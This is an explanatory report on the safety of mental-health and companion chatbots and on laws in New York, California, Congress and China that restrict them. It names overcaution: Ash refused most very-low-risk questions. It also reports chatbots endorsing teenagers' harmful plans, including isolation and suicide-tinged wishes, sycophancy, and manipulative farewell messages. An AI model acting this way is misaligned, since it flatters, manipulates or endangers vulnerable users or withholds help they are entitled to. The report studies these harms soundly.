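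In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025), a psychiatrist, tested ten chatbots, four of them built for therapy. Clark played three troubled teenagers and asked the chatbots to support six bad ideas, such as leaving school or dating a teacher. Overall, the chatbots endorsed about a third of the proposals. The two companions endorsed more than half of theirs, while ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed only one each. Three of the therapy chatbots also endorsed one each, but the fourth endorsed three, so the specialised products were no better than the general ones in this small test. Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to AI.

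JCOTS cites *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) in favour of specialised models. The study compared Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, with six general-purpose models on prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, and the others 18% to 52%. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. They tested the general-purpose models without any extra safeguards that a consumer product like ChatGPT might add, so the gap between finished products may be smaller.

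In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), however, models specialised for mental health were consistently worse than general-purpose ones at recognising a crisis, judging its severity and deciding whether to involve someone else. They also tended to underestimate the risk. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) describes a test by Kalinich and colleagues of 127 openly available models, in which extra training on mental health did not reliably improve the detection of suicidal thoughts. Newer and larger models did better whether or not they had that training.

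These findings are compatible if "built for mental health" covers very different products. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots with clinical design and testing did best, while commercial mental-health apps without clinical validation nearly always responded inadequately to a crisis. A small model with some extra training on counselling transcripts may lack both the general ability of ChatGPT and the clinical testing of Therabot. A parent choosing an app cannot easily tell whether it has been clinically tested.

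### How developers keep a chatbot to its topic

Developers have four main ways to hold a chatbot to its topic, and they often combine them. A script lets the program choose only from prewritten replies. This is the firmest limit, but Woebot shows that it can leave a chatbot much less able to understand users. Developers can also write limits into the system prompt. The generative version of Woebot had rules against diagnosing users, giving medical advice and answering off-topic questions.

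Another way is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it declines certain requests. In one test that Stamatis and colleagues repeated, Ash and the six general-purpose models refused or safely redirected nearly all clearly dangerous requests, but their responses differed much more when the danger was less obvious. Such training can also make a model too cautious. Ash directly answered only about 5% of questions that clinicians considered very low in risk, while three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. Ash would probably not tell a student writing an essay which American state has the highest suicide rate.

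The fourth method is a classifier, a separate program that sorts messages into categories. Woebot's developers trained one on many examples of on-topic and off-topic messages. It converted each message into a list of numbers, with similar messages getting similar numbers, and learned which lists belonged to which category. When a new message seemed off topic, Woebot steered the user back to the exercise. Another classifier flagged messages that suggested users might harm themselves or others. Woebot offered those users helplines and did not send the flagged messages to the language model. Ordinary code checked the model's replies for banned words and formatting errors before users saw them.

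After the two-week trial, Campellone and colleagues read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases to estimate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Here that is 3 ÷ 2,207, or about 0.14%, which would mean up to about 1,400 failures in a million replies. The review covered only what the model wrote, so it couldn't show how often the filters wrongly rejected messages.

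Those wrongly blocked messages matter a lot when the filter is meant to catch something rare. Suppose 2% of the 1,000,000 messages sent to a general assistant are personal, and its maker wants to block them. The filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Personal messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 19,000 | 9,800 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 970,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 |

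The filter makes few mistakes for its size, but about a third of the 28,800 messages it blocks are ordinary. If only 0.2% of messages were personal, it would block 1,900 personal messages and 9,980 ordinary ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, and six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI system that the team used to audit conversations flagged all six, but also five of the other 594. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations, yet nearly half of its flags were false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable when a flag only means that a clinician reads the conversation, but would be much less acceptable if each flag cut off the user.

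Combining safeguards helps, because one may catch what another misses. In an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them, Ash's language model had still directed the user to crisis services. How reliably a chatbot stays on topic may also matter legally, since some laws on companion chatbots exempt products that cannot leave their topic.

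### Refusing distressed people or answering them badly

In the invented example, the filter works as intended when it blocks 19,000 personal messages. Whether this protects anyone depends on how the chatbot would have replied and where the senders go instead. Many people have few alternatives. Nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Between Help and Harm*. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment.

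A refusal itself may also hurt someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, because they may take it as another rejection. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) cites researchers who call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The concept is a proposal and doesn't show how often this happens.

The risk of answering badly is just as real, and some people who know the technology well consider it too high. Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara, in 2025, saying that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma turns to it (Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025). His company had trained its chatbots with advice from mental health experts, so his objection extended beyond careless products. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that chatbots have improved at responding to direct statements about suicide but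 can still miss or mishandle other signs. In Clark's test, three of the ten chatbots supported a girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity".

In the study by Brewster and colleagues, general-purpose chatbots gave 25 appropriate responses and five inappropriate ones. As a rough comparison, refusing all 30 times would have been better only if an inappropriate response did, on average, more than five times as much harm as an appropriate one did good. That is possible, because a single bad answer to a suicidal teenager could be fatal. Companion chatbots gave ten appropriate responses and 35 inappropriate ones, so refusing would have been better even if a bad response did only a third as much harm as a good one did good. The case for restricting chatbots in a crisis is therefore much stronger for companions than for general assistants. This comparison assumes that a refusal does neither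 good nor harm, but a refusal with a helpline number is probably better than one without.

Handing the conversation to a person doesn't always work, because users don't always answer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), clinicians called users of the wellness chatbot Sona when they showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The clinicians first tried to reach them after about 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25 of 81 people (31%) in the first phase and 73 of 172 (42%) in the second, when they could also send text messages. These users knew that someone might contact them, so chatbot users who don't expect contact might respond even less often.

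Staffing is another obstacle. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts in a given week. Giving each of them one ten-minute call would take 200,000 hours, or the full working week of 5,000 clinicians, not counting unanswered calls or follow-up. A specialised service with a few thousand users can provide this kind of supervision. Most people in distress who use a general assistant will have to rely on what the chatbot writes, including how it refuses.

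## New York's ban on companion features for minors

Luka, Character.AI and OpenAI each decided largely for themselves what to withdraw and from whom. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which sets some of these limits by law for every company offering a chatbot in the state. Companies must check that a user is an adult before providing a chatbot that acts like a friend, flatters the user or offers personal opinions. Minors may still use chatbots and talk to them about their feelings. For people who haven't proved they are adults, the law comes close to Winer's proposal that a chatbot should behave like a computer.

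The bill passed the legislature unanimously in June, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*).

### What the law covers

The text of this law covers general-purpose chatbots, though press reports have generally called it a law on companion chatbots. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the final version of the bill, defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Replika. The original draft, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on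 Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), used the same definition for an "advanced chatbot". Legislators later changed the term to "companion" without narrowing its meaning.

A narrower New York law, in force since November 2025, already covered chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship. The new law includes those chatbots but is expressly not limited to them, so a company would struggle to argue that its general assistant is exempt. No court or regulator had applied the definition to a particular product by 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

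The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot has one of them if, at any point in a conversation, its design leads it to:

1. suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks;
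4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. ask about or comment on the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to what the user wrote;
6. use information about the user's health, well-being or personal life that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session;
7. deceive minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
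9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety limits;
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material.

The bans on promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy match much of what the Raine family alleges about ChatGPT, and few people would defend a chatbot that did either. The bans on opinions and flattery are more ambitious. In the January draft, flattery counted as unsafe only if a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final version drops that condition. No current model could comply with an absolute ban on flattery. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, even GPT-6 Astra was occasionally sycophantic when told to put accuracy first.

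It is unclear whether an occasional lapse breaks the law. The law prohibits "design features", so a company could argue that one gushing reply from a model trained to avoid flattery is an accident. The attorney general could answer that the words "at any point" make a single reply enough. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a broader version of this complaint from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

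The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 teenagers that their essays are brilliant, ten times each. The maximum penalty would be $250 million if each reply counts, $25 million if each user counts, and $25,000 if the faulty design counts as a single violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to make the company give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model could cost a large company more than the fines.

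### A homework session that turns to a break-up

Suppose a 15-year-old in Albany is using a general-purpose chatbot for a history essay when she types that her boyfriend has left her and she can't stop crying. The table applies the twelve features to replies the chatbot might give.

| Possible reply | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Break-ups can hurt a lot, and crying is a normal reaction." | Allowed | It claims no feelings and no relationship |
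| "Is there a friend or relative you could talk to tonight?" | Allowed | It responds to her message and encourages her to seek company |
| "I feel your pain." | Banned | It suggests human emotions |
| "I'm always here for you." | Probably banned | It implies a personal relationship |
| "I think he treated you badly." | Banned | It is a personal opinion, even if she asked for one |
| "You were always too good for him." | Probably banned | It flatters her |
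| "As your tutor, I suggest a short break." | Probably banned | It implies a professional relationship |
| "Let's keep this between us." | Banned | It encourages secrecy |
| The next afternoon: "Are you still upset about the break-up?" | Banned | It raises her emotions unprompted and uses personal information from an earlier session |

The law therefore still allows a chatbot to be kind. It can acknowledge a minor's distress, offer practical advice and keep discussing the subject for as long as she does, but she loses the sense that somebody in particular cares about her. Nobody seems to have tested a chatbot that follows New York's rules carefully. It would probably relieve loneliness less than the caring companion in De Freitas's experiment but more than the unemotional assistant, which was much colder than the law requires.

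The ban on opinions may change the wording of advice more than its content. The chatbot can't write "I think he treated you badly", but it can probably write "Many people would find it unkind to end a relationship by text message". The drawback is that a girl might take the second statement as fact, when she might reasonably have discounted the first as one chatbot's opinion.

Once she returns to the essay, the chatbot can probably say "This paragraph is convincing because it gives two causes" without breaking the law, since accurate and specific praise isn't flattery in the usual sense. But the law doesn't define flattery, so a cautious company might train its chatbot to praise less. The company might also stop it from playing historical figures, a popular history exercise. If she asks the chatbot to speak as Robespierre, it would be presenting itself as a human character, and the law makes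 no exception for acting.

### The limit on memory

The limit on personal information covers anything more than twelve hours old and anything from a previous session, however recent. If the girl closes the chat at nine and opens a new one ten minutes later, the chatbot may not use what she told it about the break-up. The twelve-hour limit matters only when a session lasts longer than that, and the law doesn't define "session."

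The limit on memory would prevent much of what makes a companion feel like a friend who knows the user's life. It would also protect privacy, which is perhaps the better argument for it, because memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk's month-long trial. However, the trial recruited adults, and memory may matter more to teenagers.

The limit could also weaken protection against suicide. Suppose the girl mentions on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are dangerous. A chatbot that connected the two messages would recognise an emergency. But the law bars it from using what she said about her mental health in an earlier session, with no exception for keeping her safe. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that ChatGPT would become better at noticing risks that emerge over time. Under New York's law, it could do this for a minor only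 within a session of less than twelve hours. The attorney general may decline to bring a case over a life-saving reply, but a company's lawyers can't count on that, and an exception would be easy to write.

A student with dyslexia would face a smaller version of the same problem. Her dyslexia may count as health information. If so, she would have to explain it at the start of each session, even if she had asked the chatbot to remember it.

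### Why adults have to prove their age

Although the law protects minors, its age condition affects everyone. A company may provide the twelve features only if it doesn't know that the user is under 18 and it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A company that never asks about age fails the second condition.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users in New York are minors, and 60 of those minors falsely claim to be adults. A law that relied on users' stated ages would protect only the other 40. New York's law protects each of the 100 minors until that minor gets past a proper age check. It also restricts each of the 900 adults until they pass one.

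Companies could respond by checking everybody's age, by giving everybody the restricted chatbot, or by starting with the restricted chatbot and offering the full one to adults who verify their age. The last option seems most likely for a general assistant. A programmer could keep asking for code without proving her age, though the chatbot shouldn't claim to prefer a particular programming language. A widower who wants an affectionate companion would have to verify his age. An adult wrongly classified as a minor would lose less than on Character.AI, where such a mistake ended all open-ended chat.

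The methods for checking age come from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on social media feeds. Its detailed rules start on 25 January 2027, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). Until then, S9051B sets its own requirements. Companies may believe users who say they are minors but not users who merely say they are adults. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it.

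Companies can check age without a passport. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, Vielkind (2026) describes a company that scans people's faces or looks up where they have used their email address, such as with a mortgage provider. The email check may be quick for a homeowner but less useful for an 18-year-old who has never had a mortgage or a credit card. In *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, Winecoff (2026) argues that the success of protections for young people depends partly on how companies decide who qualifies, and that policymakers must decide how to measure the performance of age checks. S9051B requires a "reasonable" method but sets no maximum error rate.

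### Whether a tutor or ChatGPT could be exempt

The law exempts chatbots that companies offer solely for customer service or information about their products, and those they offer solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". In both cases, the chatbot must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The law also exempts systems that a business uses internally, even if they can respond on other topics.

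ChatGPT can't meet the condition, even if its maker calls it a research tool, because it will discuss the French Revolution and a break-up in the same conversation. A railway company's chatbot that can only discuss trains and tickets has a much stronger case for meeting it.

A history tutor is a harder case. The law has no exemption for education, so the tutor's maker would have to argue that it provides research assistance. That argument might work for a program that finds sources, but it is less convincing for one that teaches fractions. The maker would also have to show that the tutor is *unable* to leave its subject, which is hard to prove for a program that generates replies by probability. Even Woebot's clean trial record couldn't rule out an occasional failure. A court might accept strong filters as sufficient. If it didn't, only scripted chatbots would clearly qualify.

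If a tutor responded to the girl's message by comforting her, it would be acting outside its purpose and could lose the exemption. Replying only "Let's get back to 1789" would be legally safe but unkind. The best compromise might be for ordinary code outside the model to send a fixed message with a helpline number, although the law doesn't expressly allow this.

But the tutor doesn't need an exemption. If it avoids the twelve features, it can teach 15-year-olds without checking anyone's age and still respond to the break-up with sympathy. Its maker would have to remove some encouragement, any claim to be "your tutor" and most memory of personal matters. For a school, this is probably better than a program too narrow to respond to a crying child.

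### The case for the law

Supporters mainly argue that companies have given children chatbots with dangerous features. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, criticises chatbots that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that when Hochul signed the bill, she read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Hochul said the law would end minors' access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

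Many teenagers could be affected. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The Bangor University survey showed that such figures can include a lot of ordinary questions to ChatGPT. A RAND study that Yanes also cites gives a better idea of emotional use, finding that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's examples included ChatGPT and Gemini, so the finding supports a law that covers general assistants.

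The law also lets the state act before a child is seriously hurt. A family that sues over a death must show that the chatbot caused it, which is the hardest part of cases like the Raines'. The attorney general only has to show that a company provided a banned feature to someone whose age it hadn't properly checked. A company that designs a chatbot to seem like a girlfriend also can't blame teenagers for treating it as one.

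Some experimental evidence supports targeting a chatbot's manner. If teenagers react like the adults in Kirk's trial, New York's rules could reduce attachment without making homework help worse, though they might not make teenagers any happier.

### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, opposed the bill. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, is often a useful guide to the bill's problems, but it addresses an earlier draft. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates the memo to 9 May 2026, and legislators removed several of the provisions the memo criticises.

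| Complaint in the memo | In the law that Hochul signed |
|---|---|
| It bans "I", "my" and "me" | Removed |
| It lets injured users sue for punitive damages | Removed; the attorney general enforces the law |
| It presumes that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm contributed to the injury | Removed |
| It makes model developers liable for chatbots that others run | Largely removed; the duties fall on operators |
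| It has no exemption for education | Still true, but there is a new exemption for research and technical assistance |
| It defines chatbots too broadly | Unchanged except for the name |
| It makes adults go through age checks | Still true, and the rules for checks are stricter |
| It limits memory to twelve hours | Unchanged |
| It lets the attorney general add unsafe features | Still true |
| It gives companies no chance to correct a violation before they face penalties | Still true |

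The January draft included a ban on pronouns and a private right to sue. An amended version that the New York State Senate printed under the same title contained neither. Removing the ban on pronouns was sensible, because a shopping assistant that writes "I found three options" deceives nobody, and the final law still bans a chatbot from claiming to have feelings. Removing the right to sue is more debatable. It spares small companies many weak claims, as the Business Council wanted, but enforcement now depends on the budget and priorities of one office.

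The memo's suggestion that "How can I help you today?" would count as an emotional question is far-fetched. Its example of an AI tutor telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer", is more persuasive, since this is an opinion and might be flattery. The memo also argues that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew such tools. The law doesn't require companies to withdraw them, but a company might do so if it found the rules too risky.

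The Business Council's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from important tools is too strong for the final version, because a cautious company could keep minors on a restricted chatbot. The claim would be closer to the truth if several companies stopped serving people under 18 in New York because they thought a single flattering reply could cost them $25,000.

Alex Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age verification. New York's bans on encouraging suicide and secrecy fit that approach fairly well, but the law's age condition doesn't. The law also avoids a weakness of parental controls, which depend on parents knowing that their child is using a chatbot and having time to adjust the settings.

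### Free speech and privacy

One possible free-speech objection concerns what chatbots may write. If a 16-year-old asks whether the death penalty is wrong, the chatbot can set out the arguments but can't give an opinion of its own. Some parents would welcome that, but the state would be deciding how a company's product may answer a political question, and an opinion isn't deceptive in the way a claim to be human is. New York could reply that it regulates the product's design and leaves every subject open to discussion. American courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot-generated text.

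The bans on sexual material for minors and on encouraging suicide should be easier to defend than the ban on opinions. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, the other bans could survive, because the law provides that if one part is invalid, the rest is not affected.

The other objection is that adults may have to identify themselves before they can have a lawful conversation. NetChoice, a technology trade group, makes a similar argument against the SAFE for Kids Act in a suit filed on 23 November, claiming that the state burdens the privacy of adults who want personalised feeds. New York's rules on alternatives to identity documents and on deleting data reduce this burden but don't remove it. Someone who wants to discuss an affair or an illness with a chatbot may still hesitate to have their face scanned first. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld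 a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling supports New York's position on sexual conversations, but it may not do much to justify making adults pass a check before a chatbot can express a preference between novels.

NetChoice's suit matters indirectly to chatbots because S9051B takes its age-check methods from the law NetChoice is challenging. If a judge blocked those rules, companies would probably continue under S9051B's own temporary requirements. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes a separate case in which the group is challenging a New York law that requires warning messages on websites. Neither suit challenges the chatbot law.

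### When the law takes effect

According to its text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 65 days after Hochul signed it. Levy, LaCasse and Yanes report the same date. Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gives 1 June 2027 instead, and notes that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo from the governor.

An agreement to amend the law could explain the difference. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains that a New York governor can use "chapter amendments" to change a law's wording after the legislative session ends. Governors often record such agreements in an approval memo. But an agreement alone doesn't change the date, so companies should plan for January unless the legislature passes an amendment.

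Companies may have little guidance. The attorney general may issue regulations but doesn't have to, and Bot Mutiny had found none under this law by 30 October. Until there are some, each company has to decide for itself whether a phrase such as "Great question!" is flattery. Companies will also be preparing at a busy time. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that several Californian laws affecting social media also take effect on 1 January.

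### The Virginia commission on companions as a category

New York's broad definition is consistent with an argument that Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science made in August 2026. The commission concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, because people also gradually start using general assistants for companionship. A law that covered only products marketed for companionship would miss most of the people it was meant to protect, and would encourage companies to rename their companions as assistants. The commission therefore preferred to regulate design features, whatever a company calls its product.

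However, companions responded far worse than general assistants to the simulated teenagers in Brewster and colleagues' study, so a service's category evidently helps predict its risk. A regulator with a small staff might sensibly inspect companion services first, even if the same rules apply to every service.

Regulating features also leaves legislators with a problem of definition. They no longer have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion, but they do have to decide whether "That sounds really hard" is an emotional appeal. The second question is probably the better one to argue about, because it concerns what a child reads. Some features are much easier to define than others. A company can test whether its chatbot claims to be human or brings up last week's conversation, but reasonable people may disagree about whether it flatters the user.

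New York's law still relies partly on categories, because its exemptions depend on a chatbot's purpose. But the main exemptions also depend on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't obtain one just by describing a companion chatbot as a productivity tool.

### California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, also keeps chatbots available to minors but relies more on duties for developers. According to Levy, developers must assess the risks to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks and undergo an independent audit. The law also provides for time limits and alerts to parents. Gluck told LaCasse that it bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, whereas New York's law rests on twelve broad prohibitions. OpenAI supported the Californian law.

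In Sacramento, the chatbot could probably be warmer to the 15-year-old, because "I'm always here for you" would be unlawful only if it counted as manipulation. But a time limit might interrupt her while she was still upset, and an alert could tell her parents about a conversation she meant to keep private. The alert could save her life if she were suicidal. If she were only heartbroken, she might stop confiding in the chatbot because of it, or find one that didn't send alerts.

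Audits suit harms that build up slowly, because an auditor can examine how a chatbot treats the same teenager over several weeks. Most of New York's prohibitions instead apply to individual replies, each of which may look harmless. But an audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. A company could thoroughly assess the wrong risks, much as OpenAI's tests in April 2025 looked good because none of them measured sycophancy.

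New York's approach is clearer about some requirements, such as that chatbots not claim to be human, but vague about others. California lets companies choose their methods, which is useful while there is so little evidence about teenagers. OpenAI may have found California's approach easier to support because it already had age prediction and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Its support doesn't show that the law is weak, although an audit is a bigger expense for a small competitor. A state could combine the two approaches by banning claims of human feeling outright and using audits to look for dependence.

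### The GUARD Act and Congress

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than either state by banning AI companions for minors altogether. It would also require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Because the ban depends on what counts as an AI companion, it faces the difficulty that the Virginia commission described. A narrow definition would let a teenager confide in an ordinary assistant instead, while one broad enough to include ChatGPT would also stop minors from using it for homework help.

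The GUARD Act has not become law. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap left by Congress. On 5 August, a Senate committee approved four other child online safety proposals, some dealing with chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that one of the four, on online safety for children, won a unanimous vote, but that the House and Senate still had to resolve their differences.

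In late October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. By July, twelve states had passed some kind of law on consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse, but their requirements vary, so a teenager's protection currently depends on where she is. New York's law applies only while the user is physically in the state, so the girl from Albany would lose its protection on a trip to New Jersey. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and a federal law could replace their rules with a single standard.

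## China's rules for human-like AI services, and whether adults should be restricted

New York's ban on companion features for minors will still let adults who prove their age use chatbots that are as affectionate as they like. China regulates how companion chatbots treat adults as well as minors. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

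China already limited how long minors can play video games, and the new rules take a similar approach to AI. Singer and Sheehan (2026) write in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that China had seen no chatbot deaths as widely publicised as those in the United States, but that Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.AI case. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% of whom said they wanted to talk only to AI. That is worrying, though it doesn't show that AI caused this preference.

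### Changes from the draft

The table compares the draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) with the final text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Only those with *sustained* emotional interaction |
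| User states a plan for suicide | A person takes over the chat and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company offers help and alerts the contact, but no person has to take over |
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need consent for other human-like services |
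| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and prominent risk warnings |
| Training on conversations | Needs the user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines set by the rules | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the regulator would soften the limit on training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. The final text is stricter on minors, since a parent can no longer approve a virtual boyfriend for a 15-year-old.

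The fines would be small for a large company, and the highest one applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The regulator's power to order a company to stop the service matters more, as does the requirement that app stores refuse or remove companion apps that break the rules. Companies must also assess a service's safety before launching it and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

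### Which chatbots count as companions

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework assistant is therefore exempt, but it might lose the exemption if a pupil confided in it every night and it responded as a friend would.

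Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, treats the word "sustained" as separating long-term companionship from a single customer service chat. Much personal use of general assistants falls between the two, and the rules don't say how many conversations count as sustained. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a more precise test while the rules were still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI detects the user's emotions, what it detects affects its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style.

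If the student tells her essay assistant about the break-up and it responds gently, it has arguably met the first two conditions after one message. Hong's test could therefore cover almost any chatbot that responds gently, but the word "sustained" in the final rules should prevent that.

Companies may still be more cautious than the rules require. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI services, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua did not give a reason. If the companies did this because of the rules, Chinese adults have lost features that the rules allow.

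### What companies owe their users

A company may not flatter users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. It also may not manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing human contact a goal of its service. China's ban on flattery is narrower than New York's for minors, because it applies only when the flattery causes these harms. It is also harder to enforce, since a regulator would have to show that a chatbot's praise had damaged someone's friendships, rather than a quarrel or a new job.

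Providers must tell all users that they are talking to AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also show users who show signs of dependence a pop-up or similar notice that AI wrote what they are reading. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a measure for these dependent users, but the rules apply it to everyone.

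When a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or is facing a serious financial loss, the company must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must collect these contacts' details from users, including adults, when they register.

The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Alerting the user's emergency contact has a similar drawback. A woman who tells her AI companion that her marriage makes her want to die may have named her husband as that contact, and the rules make no exception for such cases.

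Minors get a separate mode with time limits and reminders of reality, and their guardians can block characters, limit spending and see an overview of use. For older people, the rules include warnings but also promote AI companionship. Yang (杨, 2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather, thanks it, and asks the AI assistant on her phone whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. Her use is mostly practical, but it is also a habit and perhaps some company. A draft of the rules would have banned an AI companion from speaking to a widow as her late husband. The final rules dropped that ban, although Han Kun notes that separate draft rules on digital humans cover the use of dead people's identities.

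When a user asks to stop, by button, voice or keyword, the company must also end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation. This would outlaw the manipulative farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It is probably the best rule in the Chinese text because it restricts the company and helps users do what they have just said they want.

### The controls on political content

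China Daily also reports that the same rules forbid content that harms national security or honour, or that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. They ban "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects, and require training data to fit "core socialist values". These provisions do not protect users from becoming dependent on a chatbot. A companion chatbot that discussed the Tiananmen protests of 1989 frankly would probably break them even if it never flattered users or tried to keep them from ending a conversation.

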